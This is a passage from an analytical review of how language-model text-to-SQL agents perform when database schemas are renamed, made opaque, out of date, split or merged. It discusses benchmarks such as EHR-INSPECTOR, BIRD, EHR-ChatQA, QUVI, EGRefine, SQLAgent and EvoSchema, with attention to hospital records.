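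*Towards Error-Free EHRs* attributes the result to how much a model can read at once. A person has to narrow down a large database before examining it, so annotators make good use of tools that search for items or describe tables. A model that can process a million tokens has less need to do this, and the extra tools may complicate its work or lead it to stop early. When the researchers sorted 100 errors from each of four models, the most common type in every model was stopping early, before it had collected enough evidence for a verdict.

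Alternatively, Gemini may have already memorized the schema. Its account of MIMIC showed that it could name many of the tables and columns without looking anything up, so a tool that describes them would have added little information. If so, the same tool could be very useful at a hospital whose tables are new to the model, and the 0.3 points would be a poor guide to its value there.

EHR-INSPECTOR's design is another possible explanation. Before the model starts checking, it has already seen the patient's items with their most common values, which is much of what the exploration tools would return. This would make the tools redundant at any hospital, whether or not its schema was public.

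Removing the exploration tools on the renamed copy would help to decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't report that test. If the score still barely fell, memory would be an unlikely reason, whereas a much larger drop would suggest that the agent had been relying on memory when the tools were missing on the original names. A convincing test would need several runs with and without the tools on each set of names, since a single run can't distinguish a loss of 0.3 points from a loss of one or two. Without that evidence, the small loss on MIMIC isn't a good reason for a hospital to leave out exploration tools.

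EHR-INSPECTOR's recall fell on the renamed copy even though it had all its tools, which suggests that the tools, at least as it used them, didn't fully make up for the loss of the familiar names.

### Claude Opus on renamed BIRD databases

Memon and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Opus 5.5 and found no loss. In their system, the small LuthorSQL model answers a question itself if it is confident and otherwise passes it to Opus. It passed 177 of the 348 BIRD training questions to Opus, so Opus got the harder half.

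The researchers renamed these databases more thoroughly than the MIMIC-III tables. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, replaced every table and column name with one that shared no word of three or more letters with the original. It also reworded the questions, keeping names, dates and other specific values unchanged. The researchers then rewrote the gold queries to use the new names and confirmed that all 177 returned the same results as before.

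Opus answered 129 questions correctly on the renamed databases (72.88%) and 128 on the originals (72.32%). Without access to a database, it had reproduced the gold query word for word for nearly half of the full set of 348 questions. Its accuracy did not drop even though renaming every table and column had made those memorised queries useless.

However, Opus's prompt for each question included LuthorSQL's candidate queries, in up to eight groups, with a short preview of each group's results. The researchers had translated these into the new names too. Opus could therefore see the new names in working queries, with the tables already joined, before it looked anything up. Much of the schema linking was already done, even when no candidate was right. The candidates made no clear difference to accuracy on the original names, but they may well help more when the names are unfamiliar.

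Opus also had a database tool that showed more than EHR-INSPECTOR's. One command printed every table's definition with three sample rows, so Opus didn't have to guess which table to open. This works for modest-sized databases, but for a hospital database with hundreds of tables, the command would fill the prompt with definitions irrelevant to the question.

Memon and colleagues also acknowledge that renaming blocks the recall of a query's text but not of its structure. Suppose Opus remembers that BIRD's answer to a certain question divides the number of customers in one country by the total number of customers and multiplies by 100. Once it has found the right columns, it can write the same calculation with the new names. It is then recalling how the annotator interpreted the question, which is often the hardest part. It couldn't do this for a hospital's own questions, because they have no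 published answers.

The study reports that the difference is not significant, but a test on 177 questions can easily miss a small loss. If the two runs disagreed on one question in ten, for example, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about four points to a gain of about five. So a collapse on new names is very unlikely, but a loss nearly as large as EHR-INSPECTOR's is still possible.

Any of several differences between the two studies could explain why only EHR-INSPECTOR lost accuracy. Opus 5.5 is a much newer and stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it had the whole schema and candidate queries to start from. It also answered one question at a time, while EHR-INSPECTOR had to find dozens of items in a long note.

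### Databases published after training

Data that didn't exist when the model was trained avoids the problem of remembered structure, because the model has no old answers to remember. Memon and colleagues built eight databases from public data dated July 2026 or later, after Opus's training cutoff. The databases cover subjects such as drug and food recalls, earthquakes, house sales in England and Wales, Chicago crime and the knockout matches of the 2026 World Cup. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the questions and gold queries, and other models checked them, leaving 227 questions.

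This time Opus worked alone, with no candidate queries. It answered 97.36% of the questions correctly, missing six. It scored 95.59% when run through Anthropic's ordinary API instead of its coding tool.

Opus had scored only 80.17% on the 348 BIRD questions, many of which it had memorised. Not having memorised the new questions can't have helped it, so they must be easier or have cleaner gold answers, and probably both. According to Memon and colleagues, the new questions often mention the columns or codes that the query needs, which removes most of the schema linking. The checking may also have raised Opus's score slightly. The reviewing models removed 13 questions because they judged the gold query wrong, and if Opus is marked wrong on all of those, its score falls to 92.1%.

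LuthorSQL's small model scored 63.88% on the new questions and 63.22% on BIRD's. These similar scores don't establish how hard the new set is, because the underlying model was trained on all the BIRD training questions, which could have raised its score on BIRD.

The new databases may also be partly familiar to Opus. Their rows are new, but Chicago's crime records and the US Geological Survey's earthquake feed have been online for years. A model could have learned the usual field names in these sources and could recognise them in the new tables if the researchers kept those names.

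The test shows that a strong agent can answer straightforward questions almost perfectly without having seen the data or the answers. It has too few hard questions to show how much accuracy Opus would lose on them with an unfamiliar schema.

### EHR-ChatQA renames its tables from the start

Benchmark designers can avoid the problem of memorised names by replacing the original names with new ones. Lee and colleagues did this for EHR-ChatQA because they found that many models wrote queries for MIMIC-IV and eICU from memory, without exploring the schema. They intended the new names to make every such query fail, so the agent would have to use its search tools.

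All 17 MIMIC-IV tables have new names, but four of the eleven eICU tables, including `lab` and `treatment`, keep their old ones. Some eICU columns gain only an underscore, as when `labname` becomes `lab_name`. A memorized query that uses the old name still fails, but the error is easy to fix. The agent also receives written rules about each database, and the rules for MIMIC-IV mention six of the renamed tables. According to one rule, `medicationorders` holds prescriptions, while `intakerecords` holds the drugs and fluids that patients actually received. A careful hospital would give its own agent this kind of advice, but it means the agent doesn't find everything by exploring.

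The benchmark has 366 tasks. In 286 of them, the simulated user adds conditions to a question one by one. In the other 80, the user's goal changes depending on what the agent finds. For example, the user might ask about a brand-name drug, learn that there are no records of it, and then ask about the generic version. The results below are for four of the seven models, with five attempts at each task:

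| Model | Added conditions: average | At least once | All five times | Changing goals: average | At least once | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 87.1% | 35.3% | 28.5% | 53.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.7% | 87.4% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 50.0% | 2.5% |

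When the user's goals changed, o4-mini solved two thirds of the 80 tasks at least once but only 6 of them every time. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

Some gap is inevitable, because succeeding five times is harder than succeeding once. If every task were equally hard and each attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, the two rates would be

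$$\Pr(\text{at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^5, \qquad \Pr(\text{all five}) = p^5$$

With o4-mini's average of 35.8% on changing goals, this gives 89% and 0.6%. The actual figures, 66.2% and 7.5%, are much closer together because o4-mini could solve a few tasks reliably and failed about a third of them every time. Its success on the rest, more than half, depended on how the conversation went. The researchers had turned off random variation in the agent's output, so they attribute the differences between attempts to the simulated user's wording. In one of their examples, an agent asked about patients with diabetes handles "How many of those are over 65?" correctly, but when the user phrases the follow-up differently, it leaves out the diabetes condition and counts everybody.

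Lee and colleagues report scores only for the renamed databases, so their results don't show how the new names affected performance. Their analysis of failures by o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that names were not the main difficulty. In tasks that an agent failed all five times, 51.9% of the failures came from missing some of the stored values, as when an agent searched for warfarin and overlooked records under the brand name Coumadin. Another 25.9% came from faulty query logic, and the rest from gaps in medical knowledge or ignored rules. In tasks that an agent solved only some of the time, faulty queries accounted for 75% of the failures. No category covers failing to find a table, although an agent that searched for a value in the wrong table might be counted under missed values.

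### Unreliable answers with the schema in the prompt

If unfamiliar names caused this inconsistency, it should disappear when the agent doesn't have to look for them. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that allows a rough check. It uses all 365,000 patients and 31 tables in MIMIC-IV, and the agent receives the schema with each question. A model that has memorised the schema therefore has less of an advantage, because every model is given the correct names. This also means the benchmark can't test whether an agent would find the tables by itself.

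The agents were inconsistent even with the names supplied, so unfamiliar table names can't be the only cause. In four attempts at each question, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of questions and every time on 44.5%. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 83.9% and 58.3%. The sizes of these gaps aren't comparable with those in EHR-ChatQA, which used different tasks and models.

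Qiao and colleagues were mainly interested in questions that the data can't answer. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in a single condition, so that the database can answer one but not the other. For example, an agent has to find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. The only dose on record is from 09:00, and the potassium result is from 10:00, so the agent should report that there is no such dose and show why. One incorrect response gave the 09:00 dose.

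Seven large models averaged 62.2% on the answerable questions and 37.9% on the unanswerable ones. This compares two kinds of question, so, like EHR-ChatQA, it doesn't measure the effect of new names. It does show that error messages give little protection once an agent has the right names. GPT-5.4 failed 21.7% of the answerable questions and 44.2% of the unanswerable ones. In nearly all of these failures, none of its tool calls had produced an error (20.2% of the answerable questions and 42.4% of the unanswerable ones).

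## Names that say nothing, and the value of looking them up

Renaming a column can hurt an agent in two ways. The agent can no longer guess the name, and it may no longer be able to tell from the name what the column holds. Descriptive renaming, like that of EHR-INSPECTOR's tables, mostly causes the first problem. Opaque names such as `c_06e4c` cause both, unless something connects them with their meanings.

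### A business vocabulary over the tables

QUVI, the agent that Khoeurn and colleagues studied, uses a semantic layer, a file that lists business terms and gives the table and column behind each one. A hospital's layer might have an entry for "admission time", with a short description and the location `t_8e107.c_06e4c`. By February 2026, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, QUVI ranked first on all three Spider 2.0 leaderboards, including Snow, where its execution accuracy was 94.15%.

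QUVI has three tools. The first lists the business terms and their descriptions, but not the real table and column names. The second, the translator, takes a request in business terms, such as the number of patients by admission source, and returns SQL with the real names. The third runs the agent's final query and ends the attempt. The prompt forbids the agent from querying the database's own catalogue of tables. The translator can't express every query because it joins only tables that have a direct link. The agent therefore usually calls it several times, reads the names from the SQL it returns, and writes the final query itself.

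Taking the translator away therefore removes both a program that writes SQL and the agent's view of the real names. To measure the two separately, the researchers compared three versions of the agent:

- One has the translator.
- One has a read-only lookup in its place. The agent submits business terms and gets back the table and column for each, but no query.
- One has neither, and its prompt tells it to infer the real names from the business terms.

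If SR is the success rate, measured as execution accuracy, the effect of removing the translator splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{translator}}-\mathrm{SR}_{\text{neither}}}_{\text{effect of removal}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{translator}}-\mathrm{SR}_{\text{lookup}}}_{\text{writing SQL}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{lookup}}-\mathrm{SR}_{\text{neither}}}_{\text{seeing the names}}$$

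This is true by arithmetic, whatever the lookup does. It is informative only if the lookup reveals about as much as the translator, so the researchers counted the columns whose names the agent had seen before its final query. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original names, the agent had seen an average of 19.7 column names with either tool. It had seen 90% of the gold query's columns when using the translator and 92% when using the lookup.

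### Opaque names with a guide to their meaning

The main test used 135 questions about 30 SQLite databases from Spider 2.0-Lite. For the copies with opaque names, the researchers updated the locations in the semantic layer but kept all the business terms. They also made a version in which the descriptions of those terms were out of date. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

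| Model | Names | Translator | Lookup | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| | Opaque | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 |
| | Opaque, outdated descriptions | 69.1 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Original | 59.5 | 64.2 | 51.6 |
| | Opaque | 47.4 | 60.7 | 14.8 |
| | Opaque, outdated descriptions | 35.8 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | 15.6 | 20.7 | 16.8 |
| | Opaque | 10.4 | 17.8 | 6.2 |
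| | Opaque, outdated descriptions | 5.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |

Removing the translator lowered Gemini's success by only 3.2 points on the original names, which is not statistically significant, but by 56.8 points on the opaque names. The formula separates two effects behind these results. Having the translator write SQL lowered success by 8.4 points on either set of names, compared with the lookup. Seeing the real names raised success by 11.6 points when Gemini could guess most of them and by 65.2 points when it couldn't. These two effects explain the results better than calling the tool unnecessary or indispensable, as a developer who tested only one set of names might.

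This comparison shows that a tool that looks useless when names are familiar can be essential when they are not. No comparison of this kind was available for EHR-INSPECTOR's exploration tools.

Gemini guessed so well because the business terms resemble the real names. For example, `Album__albumId` refers to the column `AlbumId`. The databases are also public, so Gemini may have remembered some of the names. Opaque names block both memory and inference, so the fall from 76.8% to 22.2% doesn't show how much each contributed.

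Even the 22.2% wasn't guesswork, because the agent could copy new names from the sample SQL in some of the semantic layer's descriptions, where the researchers had put them. For 24 of the questions, the agent's list of terms contained no new names, and none of the three models solved any of these in three runs without a translator or lookup.

Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, shows the same pattern with larger losses. Opaque names lowered its score by 3.5 points with the lookup and 12.1 with the translator. With opaque names and the translator, it reached the limit of 20 tool calls about twice as often as with the original names. Names that a strong model can work out may also be effectively opaque to a weaker one. Gemini and Qwen3.5-27B were both tested on 197 questions about databases in BigQuery, Google's cloud database service, where a table's full name includes a project and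 a dataset. With the original names and neither tool, Gemini scored 58.2% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 9.6%. Qwen3.5-27B reached 57.9% with the lookup.

Several of the translator's faults are specific to this system, so a better translator would presumably narrow the gap. On the SQLite databases, Gemini lost about five questions per run because it called the tool in the wrong format, and roughly one in ten of the layer's predefined calculations failed to compile. One BigQuery question, about which port in a certain region lay most often within the winds of named tropical storms, needed three tables that the layer didn't link. The translator dropped one of them without warning, and the agent then tried the forbidden catalogue query, which ended the attempt. With the lookup, the agent looked up seven terms at once, got all their locations, and wrote the join itself.

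Khoeurn and colleagues conclude from repeated runs that a difference of a few points between single runs could be chance. Gemini's overall score with the translator varied by at most 2.2 points between runs on the SQLite questions, but about one question in five switched between right and wrong from any one run to another. On BigQuery the overall score varied by up to 6.1 points.

The drop to 22.2% also depends on restrictions that most database agents don't have. An ordinary agent could list the tables, or read the error message after a bad guess and try again. The agent in this study could run only one query, so it had to get the names right beforehand. The opaque names couldn't be guessed, but the business terms were available throughout, so an agent with the lookup could always find out what `c_06e4c` meant. Opaque names do little harm to a strong model that has a complete and correct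 guide to them, but these results don't show how it would cope with a list of codes and no guide.

### When the guide is out of date

Someone also has to keep the guide up to date. In the version with outdated descriptions, the lookup and the translator still returned the correct new names, but 213 of the layer's 2,312 descriptions (9%) contained old names. With the translator, Gemini scored 10.9 points lower than on the original names, and about half of that loss came from queries that used old names from the descriptions. It had lost only one point on opaque names with corrected descriptions, so nearly all of the loss came from the outdated descriptions.

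The lookup protected Gemini fairly well against outdated descriptions, but not the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. With the lookup, Qwen scored 60.7% when the descriptions were current and 37.5% when they were outdated, even though it could have looked up every correct name in both cases. The researchers don't analyse these failures, but the model probably copied old names from the descriptions. A richer lookup, which returned every column of a table with its type and description, raised the score with outdated descriptions to 45.7%.

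Outdated descriptions may do slightly more harm than these comparisons suggest. When the researchers replaced old table names in the descriptions, they also replaced ordinary English words that matched them, which garbled some of the supposedly correct text.

### Synonyms and abbreviations

Other researchers have studied what happens when a model has the right names in front of it but can't easily connect them with the question. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.Spider*, altered column names in Spider's databases and gave the models the altered schema. In one test they used synonyms, such as `nation` for `country`. In another they used abbreviations, such as `rank-pts` for `ranking-points`. They kept only questions whose gold query used a changed column, and compared each model's accuracy on the same questions before and after:

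| Model | Before synonyms | After synonyms | Before abbreviations | After abbreviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 48.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% | 25.6% |
| T5-3B | 64.2% | 41.6% | 66.0% | 50.7% |
| PICARD | 73.0% | 56.5% | 74.9% | 64.7% |

T5 is a family of Google language models, trained further here on Spider. PICARD, the best system on Spider at the time, constrains the SQL that T5-3B can write.

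Six of the seven systems in this comparison lost more accuracy to synonyms than to abbreviations, even though a synonym keeps a name's meaning and an abbreviation obscures it. This is probably because the people who wrote Spider's questions could see the schema and often reused words from its column names, so a model trained on Spider can do well by matching words. The abbreviation `rank-pts` still looks something like "ranking points", but the synonym `nation` looks nothing like "country". When `winner_name` became `champ_name`, PICARD mishandled a question about the three youngest winners. The losses from synonyms therefore come largely from broken word matching and are a weaker measure of how well a model understands poor names.

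The same study also changed the form of the data, for example by splitting `fullname` into `firstname` and `lastname`, or by replacing a column for sex with a yes-or-no column called `is_male`. PICARD's accuracy on the affected questions fell from 88.7% to 43.7%, a much larger drop than renaming alone caused.

Newer language models rely less on matching words, but names still affect them. In *SNAILS*, Luoma and Kumar (2025) measured how close table and column names come to ordinary language. They found that models from OpenAI, Meta and Google wrote more accurate queries when the names were closer to it. They suggested giving the model readable names through views, which are saved queries that users can treat as tables. A view can show a column under a better name without changing the original.

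### Choosing better names by experiment

*EGREFINE* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turned this suggestion into a procedure. The method first has a language model check each column name and mark those that might cause confusion. It skips foreign keys and other columns that probably link tables. For each marked column, the model looks at the neighbouring columns and 20 sample values and proposes three new names.

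EGRefine then tests every proposal. It puts the new name into a temporary view, has two text-to-SQL systems answer the questions whose gold query uses that column, and compares their accuracy with accuracy under the old name. It adopts the best new name only if accuracy rises by at least five percentage points. The final views look like this one, for a table of Czech districts in BIRD:

```sql
CREATE VIEW district_readable AS
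SELECT district_id, A3 AS region_name
FROM district;
```

The main test used the abbreviated databases from *Dr.Spider*. Three systems answered the questions: C3, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, all running on Qwen3.5-27B. Only C3 and DIN-SQL had also judged the new names.

| System | Original names | Abbreviated | Model's first choice, untested | Names chosen by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 72.77% | 70.87% | 72.34% | 73.43% |
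| DIN-SQL | 80.41% | 76.73% | 75.85% | 79.21% |
| MAC-SQL | 63.79% | 59.59% | 57.17% | 60.22% |

Two of the three systems did worse with the untested names than with the abbreviations, even though the untested names look reasonable to a language model. The model's first choice was rejected after testing for 60–80% of the columns, most often in favor of the old name.

Wang and colleagues also express the gains as a share of the accuracy lost to abbreviation. DIN-SQL recovered 67% of its loss, MAC-SQL 15% and C3 135%. These percentages are unreliable because the losses are small, between 1.9 and 4.2 points. The scores before and after abbreviation may also come from different sets of questions. Spider's original set has 1,034 questions, while the abbreviated set has 2,853, many of them repeats, and includes only questions that use a changed column. PICARD's accuracy on the original names differed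 by 4.4 points between the two sets, so if the "original" scores here come from the full Spider set, the choice of questions alone could explain losses of this size. The comparison between abbreviated and chosen names doesn't have this problem.

EGRefine renamed only 81 of the 1,985 columns, which explains why the overall gains are modest. On the 633 questions that use a renamed column, C3 and DIN-SQL each gained more than 11 points. EGRefine left many abbreviations alone because the model could already interpret them. For example, accuracy was 92% when the column for a pet's weight was named `wt`.

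MAC-SQL gained only 2.8 points on those 633 questions, partly because clearer names sometimes led it to rewrite a query that was already right. After `gf` was renamed `government_form`, its query for the number of types of government in Africa left out the count.

### A wrong name that raised accuracy

On BIRD, where the column names are the designers' own, EGRefine renamed 28 of 798 columns, and overall accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The method can also choose wrong names. In the district table, where the column names are codes, EGRefine changed `A3` to `region_name`, `A12` to `population_density` and `A16` to `total_population`. The published examples present all three as successes, but according to BIRD's column descriptions, `A12` holds the unemployment rate in 1995 and `A16` the number of crimes committed in 1996.

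A wrong name can pass the test because the test often uses very few questions. The accuracy score rose by 0.25 for both columns. If only two questions use a column, the two judging systems make four attempts in total, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 0.25. With ten questions or fewer, one extra correct answer is always enough to reach the five-point threshold. EGRefine also picks the best of three proposals, which gives three chances for a name to pass by luck.

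A wrong name could be worse than an unhelpful code. If a user asks for the population density of a district, an agent that sees `A12` has reason to look for documentation, but one that sees `population_density` will use that column and return the unemployment rate with no sign of an error. A hospital that used this method would need someone who knows the data to approve every new name.

The gains on new questions are also uncertain, because EGRefine chose the names using the same questions that produced the final scores. Wang and colleagues tried the BIRD names on 96 fresh questions and report that C3's accuracy rose from 47.92% to 48.96%, which is an increase from 46 correct answers to 47.

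Written explanations may matter more than names. BIRD comes with optional hints, which can explain what a column holds or how to calculate a figure. Without new names, the hints raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, depending on the system. This overstates what ordinary documentation could do, because each hint was written for a particular question. In a fairer comparison on the abbreviated Spider databases, a language model wrote a one-line description of each marked column. C3 scored 70.8% with no help, 72.5% with the descriptions, 73.5% with the new names and 74.7% with both. This comparison favored the new names, because EGRefine had tested them while the descriptions were untested.

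Poor names are also not always the main obstacle. On BEAVER, a benchmark built from real company data warehouses, none of the three systems answered more than 8% of the 88 questions correctly with the original names. The typical gold query there is over 3,300 characters long and joins several tables. EGRefine had too few correct answers to compare, so it renamed no columns. It also can't start without questions paired with gold queries, which a hospital may not have.

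### Exploring before the first question

An agent can also study a database by itself before it receives any questions. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), which describes a text-to-SQL system for Oracle databases, notes that few studies deal with private databases whose names differ sharply from those in training and whose schema the system must fetch live. In *SQLAgent*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem with a system that practises on a database and keeps notes.

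In SQLAgent, a language model practices by building queries step by step. At each step it chooses an action, such as adding a column, a filter or a join, then writes a complete query and runs it. If the query returns rows, the model describes in plain language what the query retrieves, and SQLAgent stores the description, the query and the part of the schema involved. If the query fails, SQLAgent gives that path a lower priority. Practice stops when the stored examples cover 90% of the columns, or after 300 attempts.

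When a user asks a question, one agent searches for relevant columns and adds the keys needed to join their tables. Another retrieves the stored examples that best fit the question and those columns, then writes the query. If the query fails, the agents drop the columns they didn't use, repeat the search and try again.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on the 547 questions of Spider 2.0-Snow, whose databases average about 800 columns.

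| Version | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic system, no practice | 14.26% |
| Basic system with stored examples | 20.10% |
| Two agents with stored examples | 25.78% |
| Two agents without stored examples | 14.26% |
| Descriptions written from the schema alone | 8.22% |

The two agents did better than the basic system only when they had the stored examples. The descriptions written from the schema alone did worst. As with EGRefine's untested names, a model's unchecked guesses about a database seem to have done more harm than good. The researchers ran each version only once, but a difference of 11 or 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

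The practice runs often revealed structure that the schema doesn't show. In one online shop's data, product names are inside a nested list in a column called `ITEMS`. The basic system tried to read `item_name` directly, and the query failed. SQLAgent had already found and stored a query that unpacks the list, so it could reuse the pattern to find which product customers most often bought with a particular T-shirt.

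A query that runs successfully is only weak evidence that the model understands the columns it used. Suppose a model decides that `c_06e4c` holds discharge times when it really holds admission times. A query on that column will run and return plausible dates, and SQLAgent will store the query with the wrong description. Later answers could repeat the mistake. Jiang and colleagues didn't test opaque names, and their method gives more weight to columns that already have documentation. The gain from exploration is therefore good evidence that agents benefit from working examples, but not that they can discover what unlabelled columns mean.

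The practice uses about 467,000 tokens, the units in which models process text, for a database with some 800 columns. Each question then takes about 16,400 tokens, compared with 76,200 for a method that reads the schema in pieces. After eight questions, the tokens saved exceed those used in practice, provided that the schema stays the same. If it changes, the stored examples can go out of date.

Exploration also helped newer models. It raised GPT-5's score from 22.5% to 32.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 30.0% to 39.1% when a question counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right. These scores are far below the 94.15% that QUVI reached on the same benchmark with a newer model and a ready-made semantic layer. The two systems differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap comes from the layer.

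Exploration also raises a privacy concern for hospitals, because SQLAgent runs up to 300 attempts on the live database and the results could include patients' records. Jiang and colleagues recommend giving the system read-only access and applying the organisation's own access controls.

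## Added, split and merged tables

Adding a table leaves every existing query valid, but it is riskier when an agent writes a new query for each question, because the agent has one more table to choose from. If the new table resembles the right one, the agent may pick it by mistake. Even if the agent chooses correctly, the new table's definition lengthens the prompt or requires an extra tool call. The most awkward case is a new table that holds a second version of a fact the database already records, because a query on either table returns a believable answer.

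### Ordered drugs and administered drugs

MIMIC-IV keeps the `prescriptions` table from MIMIC-III, which holds the drugs that clinicians ordered, and adds `emar`, which holds the drugs that patients actually received. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that staff fill `emar` by scanning barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine. The two tables can differ, for example when a doctor cancels an order before the first dose.

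Suppose a pharmacist asks, "How many patients received vancomycin?" An agent might run either of these queries:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) FROM prescriptions
WHERE lower(drug) LIKE '%vancomycin%';

SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) FROM emar
WHERE lower(medication) LIKE '%vancomycin%'
  AND event_txt = 'Administered';
```

The upper query counts patients with an order for the antibiotic. The lower one counts patients with a recorded dose, which is closer to what the pharmacist asked. Its last line is necessary because `event_txt` can also be `Not Given` or `Delayed`, according to the documentation of MIMIC's *emar* table. It can also be `Applied`, so the agent should check which values mean that a patient got the drug.

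The lower query also has a gap, because the hospital introduced barcode scanning partway through the years that MIMIC-IV covers. Johnson and colleagues date the introduction to 2014–2016, while the table's documentation gives 2011–2013. Either way, many earlier patients have orders but no record of administration. Over the whole database, the upper query therefore probably counts too many patients and the lower one too few. To limit the count to later years, the agent would have to use `anchor_year_group` in the `patients` table, because MIMIC shifts every patient's dates. That column gives the real period only as a range of years.

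An agent that remembers MIMIC-III will probably write the upper query, because MIMIC-III has no `emar` table. The query runs on MIMIC-IV without an error because the table and column names it uses are the same in both databases. Reading the documentation may not help. The page on MIMIC's *prescriptions* table describes the `drug` column as "a free-text description of the medication administered", although the table holds orders.

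Questions about doses involve a third table, `emar_detail`. If a nurse gives 200 mg as two 100 mg tablets, this table has three rows, one for the whole administration and one for each tablet. A single tablet usually produces two rows, according to MIMIC's *emar_detail* documentation. An agent that joins the table to `emar` and counts rows will therefore usually report at least twice as many administrations as there were.

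### How EvoSchema alters a database

*EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of such changes by altering the databases behind questions from BIRD. It adds, removes, renames, splits and merges both columns and tables, which makes ten types of change. The wording of the questions stays the same.

One question asks for the ID, sex and diagnosis of every patient with an albumin level below 3.5. The original schema has a `patient` table and a `laboratory` table. The version with added tables also has `appointment` and `doctor`. The split version divides the laboratory columns among three tables, and the merged version puts patients and results in a single table.

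GPT-3.5 proposed the new names, while GPT-4 split and merged the tables and rewrote the gold queries to fit. Around 30% of these splits and merges were low quality. People therefore checked those in the test set, which took about 175 hours, but not those in the training set.

The added tables came from each question's own BIRD database. Each question got one to three of them, typically two, and the gold query stayed the same. In the "original" condition, the model saw only the tables relevant to the question, so much of the schema linking was already done. The condition with added tables is therefore closer to normal use.

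Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of each of four small open models (Code Llama, Mistral, Llama 3 and SQLCoder), one on the original schemas only and the other on the altered schemas as well. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without further training. All six models date from 2023 or 2024. None had tools, and each received the schema in its prompt and wrote a query.

The table gives two scores for Code Llama and GPT-4. Table-match F1 compares the tables in the model's query with those in the gold query.

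| Schema | Table-match F1: Code Llama, original schemas only | Code Llama, altered schemas too | GPT-4 | Execution accuracy: Code Llama, original schemas only | Code Llama, altered schemas too | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.77 | 90.42 | 88.98 | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Renamed tables | 88.84 | 90.32 | 88.45 | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Added tables | 57.88 | 89.50 | 85.79 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
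| Split tables | 71.99 | 81.55 | 80.68 | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| Merged tables | 85.29 | 87.03 | 86.99 | 43% | 45% | 45% |

### Models that joined every table in the prompt

Renaming tables lowered F1 by less than one point for the first version of Code Llama, while adding tables lowered it by 32 points. The researchers read the faulty queries and found that models trained on the original schemas tended to join every table in the prompt. These models had seen only relevant tables in training, so joining all of them had always been a good strategy.

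A short calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a question needs $k$ tables, the prompt contains $a$ irrelevant ones, and the model joins them all. Recall is then 1 and precision is $k/(k+a)$, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{2k+a}$$

Selecting every needed table plus two irrelevant ones gives an F1 of 50 if the question needs one table and 67 if it needs two. The score of 57.88 lies between these values.

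An unnecessary join can also change the answer. If the albumin query joins `appointment` as well, every patient without an appointment disappears from the result, and a patient with four appointments appears four times unless the query removes duplicates. Some unnecessary joins do no harm, which may be why execution accuracy didn't fall by more than 18 points.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained Code Llama on the original schemas with irrelevant tables in the prompts, and its F1 on added tables rose from 57.88 to 88.01. The earlier 32-point drop therefore came mostly from how the model was trained, and it doesn't show how much a few extra tables normally reduce F1. In another experiment, the model trained only on original schemas still fell from 87.24 to 61.13, even though the test questions came from the same databases as the training questions.

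GPT-4, which hadn't learned this habit, lost about three points of F1 when tables were added but no execution accuracy. Execution accuracy can hide errors, though, because a wrong query and the gold query may both return nothing, so people also graded 200 answers for each type of change. They marked 62% of GPT-4's answers correct on the original schemas and 56% with added tables. Chance could easily explain a six-point difference between samples of this size, but not Code Llama's fall from 65% to 46%.

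Current models are likely to cope at least as well as GPT-4 did. Memon and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on BIRD questions, and it answered about 80% correctly even though its database tool could print every table in the database, relevant or not. They didn't run a version with the irrelevant tables removed, so the effect of those tables on its accuracy is unknown. BIRD's databases are also small, averaging about seven tables each.

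### Split, merged and missing tables

Splitting a table forces the agent to find more tables and join them correctly. Suppose a hospital splits a laboratory table into one table for albumin results and another for white cell counts. A patient who had both tests on three days has three rows in each new table. If the agent joins the tables on the patient's ID but not the date, it gets nine pairs, six of which combine results from different days.

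Training on altered schemas helped less with split tables than with added ones. It raised Code Llama's execution accuracy on split tables from 38% to 46%, still well below the 57% it reached on the original schemas. The unchecked errors in the training data may be partly responsible. Part of the gap could also come from harder questions, because the question sets differed. The researchers had to fill the altered databases with synthetic values and drop any question whose gold query no longer ran, which left 824 questions for split tables and 569 for merged ones, compared with 1,068 for the original schemas.

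Queries on merged tables need fewer joins, and the models usually chose the right table but had more trouble with the columns. GPT-4's F1 for columns fell from 80.78 to 68.13, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the large number of columns in one table. Its execution accuracy fell by only two points, possibly because a merged table can keep two key columns with identical values, so a model can choose a different column from the one in the gold query and still get the right answer.

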